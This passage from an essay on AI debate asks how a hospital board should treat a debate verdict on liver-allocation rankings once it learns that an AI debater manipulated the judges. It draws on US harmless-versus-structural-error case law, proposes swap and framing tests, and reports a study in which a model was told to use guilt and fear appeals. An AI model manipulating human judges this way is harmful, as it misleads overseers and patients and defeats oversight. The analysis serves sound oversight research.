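The calculation assumes that right and wrong sides manipulate judges equally often. If four in five manipulators are on the wrong side, the defender's manipulation is also evidence against the ranking. It would happen in 20% of debates if the ranking were permissible and 80% if it were not, which divides the odds by four. The board member should then be only about 59% confident that the ranking is permissible, even though the judge found for it. To decide how much a discovered manipulation should count, the board needs to know which side tends to manipulate judges, and it cannot learn that without an answer key.

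Defenders of the gambling model cannot describe this case the same way, because they think there was no right answer for the manipulation to favour. The debater could still argue that a fair debate would have ended with the same verdict, but that would not justify the verdict, because the fair debate never took place.

Under the perfect model, a judge who is manipulated into the right answer has reached it without the guarantee that the procedure is supposed to provide. Anyone who can check the answer directly may still accept it, but everyone else has lost their reason for relying on the verdict.

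### Harmless and structural errors

Courts also have to decide what to do with a verdict after discovering an error. American criminal law distinguishes errors that may be harmless from those that undermine the whole trial. The leading statement of this distinction is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante was in prison, where other inmates were threatening him. He confessed to a murder after a fellow inmate, who was a paid FBI informant, offered him protection in return for the truth. Prosecutors used the confession at the murder trial, and the Court held that it was coerced.

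Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices classified the use of a coerced confession as a *trial error*, one that occurs while the two sides present their cases. An appeal court can compare such an error with the rest of the evidence, and the conviction stands if the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. A *structural error* affects the framework of the whole trial, so no one can weigh its effect in this way. Their examples were a biased judge and a defendant with no lawyer. A different majority found that the confession was not harmless, because without it the jury might not have believed the other evidence, and Fulminante received a new trial.

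Four justices thought courts should never ask whether a coerced confession was harmless. They wanted to keep the older rule that such a confession invalidates a conviction, whether or not it is true and however strong the other evidence is. This is close to how manipulation works under the gambling model. The majority emphasised that the central purpose of a criminal trial is to decide whether the defendant is guilty, which is closer to the trial model.

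Applied to debate, the distinction would make a single speech full of jargon a trial error, and a bribed judge a structural one. A judge who understood almost nothing would probably also count as a structural error, because that would affect every part of the debate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017) gives three reasons why an error may be structural, and they support different models:

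- The right exists to protect something other than the accuracy of the verdict, such as a defendant's freedom to conduct their own defence. This fits the gambling model, on which patients may have a claim to a fair hearing whatever its effect on accuracy.
- The effect of the error is too hard to measure. Someone who holds the trial model can accept this as a practical rule for debates on value questions, where nobody can count the resulting mistakes.
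- The error always makes the trial fundamentally unfair. On the gambling model, this alone deprives a verdict of its standing, while on the trial model it matters because such a trial is also unreliable.

In this legal sense, an error is harmless if it did not contribute to the verdict. Courts can check this without first deciding whether the verdict was true, so the hospital can do the same for a debate on livers. The organisers could remove the jargon from the transcript, show the plain version to new judges, and see whether they reach the same verdict. If nearly all of them do, the manipulation probably made no difference.

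Showing how a fair debate would have ended would satisfy someone who holds the trial model. It should not satisfy a strict defender of the gambling model, for whom the actual debate was still unfair. That defender has to treat every breach as structural, even a single misleading phrase. A more workable version of the gambling model would set tolerances in the rules beforehand. Everyone might agree, for example, that a misleading phrase does not make a debate unfair if the opponent had a chance to correct it. The debate would then be fair by the rules that people accepted, so the organisers would not be excusing an unfair debate afterwards.

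American law also assigns the burden of proof. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), the main witness at a murder trial had falsely testified that he had never seen a psychiatrist, and the prosecutors knowingly let the statement stand. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial because there was a reasonable likelihood that a correction would have affected the jury's judgement. In effect, the side that benefits from such an error must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the verdict. By the same reasoning, if the organisers knew that a debater had misquoted the survival forecasts and kept quiet, the hospital should have to show that the error did not affect the outcome, because patients are in a poor position to prove that it did.

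### When to reopen a verdict

The models differ in which discoveries justify reopening a verdict. Under the perfect model, it is enough to discover that an assumption of the proof failed. The judge can then ask the affected question again in plain words, or the organisers can repeat the debate.

Under the trial model, the hospital should reopen a verdict if manipulation probably affected it and the mistake would be serious enough to justify the effort. It should also do so if strong new evidence suggests that the verdict was wrong, even if the debate was perfectly fair. Such evidence could be a corrected simulation showing that the ranking saves fewer years of life than anyone thought. The old verdict still has some value, so the board can combine it with the new one, weighting each by its reliability.

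On the gambling model, a breach justifies a new debate whether or not it changed the verdict, unless it was within the agreed tolerances. The manipulated debate settled nothing, so the board should give its verdict no weight. But if the debate was fair, better arguments found later do not show that the verdict was wrong. The hospital may then hold another debate only if the rules already provided for one, say every five years or whenever the forecasts change substantially.

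A late discovery can also make a remedy harder to get. Kentel Weaver, the defendant in the 2017 case, was on trial for murder when a court officer kept the public out of the courtroom for two days of jury selection. The defence lawyer did not object, and Weaver raised the issue only five years after the conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this kind of error is structural and that a defendant who objects at trial and raises the issue on direct appeal generally gets a new trial automatically. But because the objection came late, Weaver had to show a reasonable probability of a different result or, as the Court assumed for the sake of argument, that the trial was fundamentally unfair. The Court found that Weaver had shown neither.

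One of the Court's reasons applies well to debate. A trial judge who hears an objection in time can fix the problem or explain the decision, and the organisers of a debate could let each debater object to a speech before the judge decides. Another reason, that a new trial becomes harder as witnesses forget and evidence disappears, applies less well. The organisers can keep a complete transcript of an AI debate, and perhaps the AI systems too, and rerun it years later.

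Under the trial model, there is little reason for a strict deadline, because a wrong verdict about the ranking would keep harming new patients. Under the gambling model, a deadline can be one of the rules that make the procedure fair, if people accepted it beforehand and had a realistic chance to discover a breach in time. Few participants in the detective experiment could name the manipulating side, so if nobody checked the transcripts, a deadline of a few days would protect almost no one.

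### Tests that work without an answer key

On a value question, organisers cannot check accuracy directly, but they can still run a swap test, in which the two sides trade a feature of style such as jargon. If judges favour the ranking in 59% of debates when its defender uses jargon and in 41% when its opponent does, jargon is affecting their verdicts. The organisers must keep the reasons the same in both versions, because a longer speech may win by including an additional argument, which is not manipulation.

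Organisers can also test for framing by giving different judges the same fact in two forms, such as the proportion of patients who would survive under the ranking and the proportion who would die. The forms are equivalent, so neither gives a better reason, and a difference between the verdicts reveals a weakness that a debater could exploit. An appeal to imagine being Ana has no equivalent version. A swap test could show that the appeal moves judges, but people who disagree about the ranking may also disagree about whether the appeal should move them.

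To check whether both sides are confusing the judges, organisers can compare verdicts on the original transcript with verdicts on a plain version of both speeches. Judges who are partly guessing tend to split more evenly, so if 80% agree after reading the plain version and only 55% after reading the original, the original language is probably confusing them. An even split alone may just mean that the arguments are balanced. Asking judges what each debater said would help to show whether they were confused or found the arguments equally strong.

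The number of manipulative passages in a transcript can be a poor guide to how much it changes people's views. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, who either discussed a topic with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided information cards. Some of the topics were disputed public policies, which are closer to the liver question than detective stories are. The researchers told the model to argue for one side. When they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, an AI judge found these in 30.3% of its responses on public policy, compared with 8.8% when they did not. The model changed people's views on policy more than the cards did under both sets of instructions, with no significant difference between the two.

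More manipulation in the transcript therefore did not mean more influence on the reader. Under the gambling model, organisers can still use a count of manipulative passages to find possible breaches of the rules. Under the trial model, a count is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on judges. But as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, a change in people's views is not proof of manipulation, because good arguments also change views. They also found that effects in India generally differed from those in the other two countries, so organisers should run these tests on the kind of people who will judge the debate.

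Organisers could also tell the judges afterwards exactly how each debater tried to influence them, and ask whether they stand by their verdict. If the influence worked only because it was hidden, some judges should change their minds. A judge who says "I was impressed by the terminology, and I can't now say what it meant" has given the organisers a good reason to reopen the case. But judges may also invent a respectable reason for a verdict they have already given, and pressure may still work on a judge who knows about it. Organisers should therefore show the same explanation and a plain transcript to new judges, who have no earlier verdict to defend.
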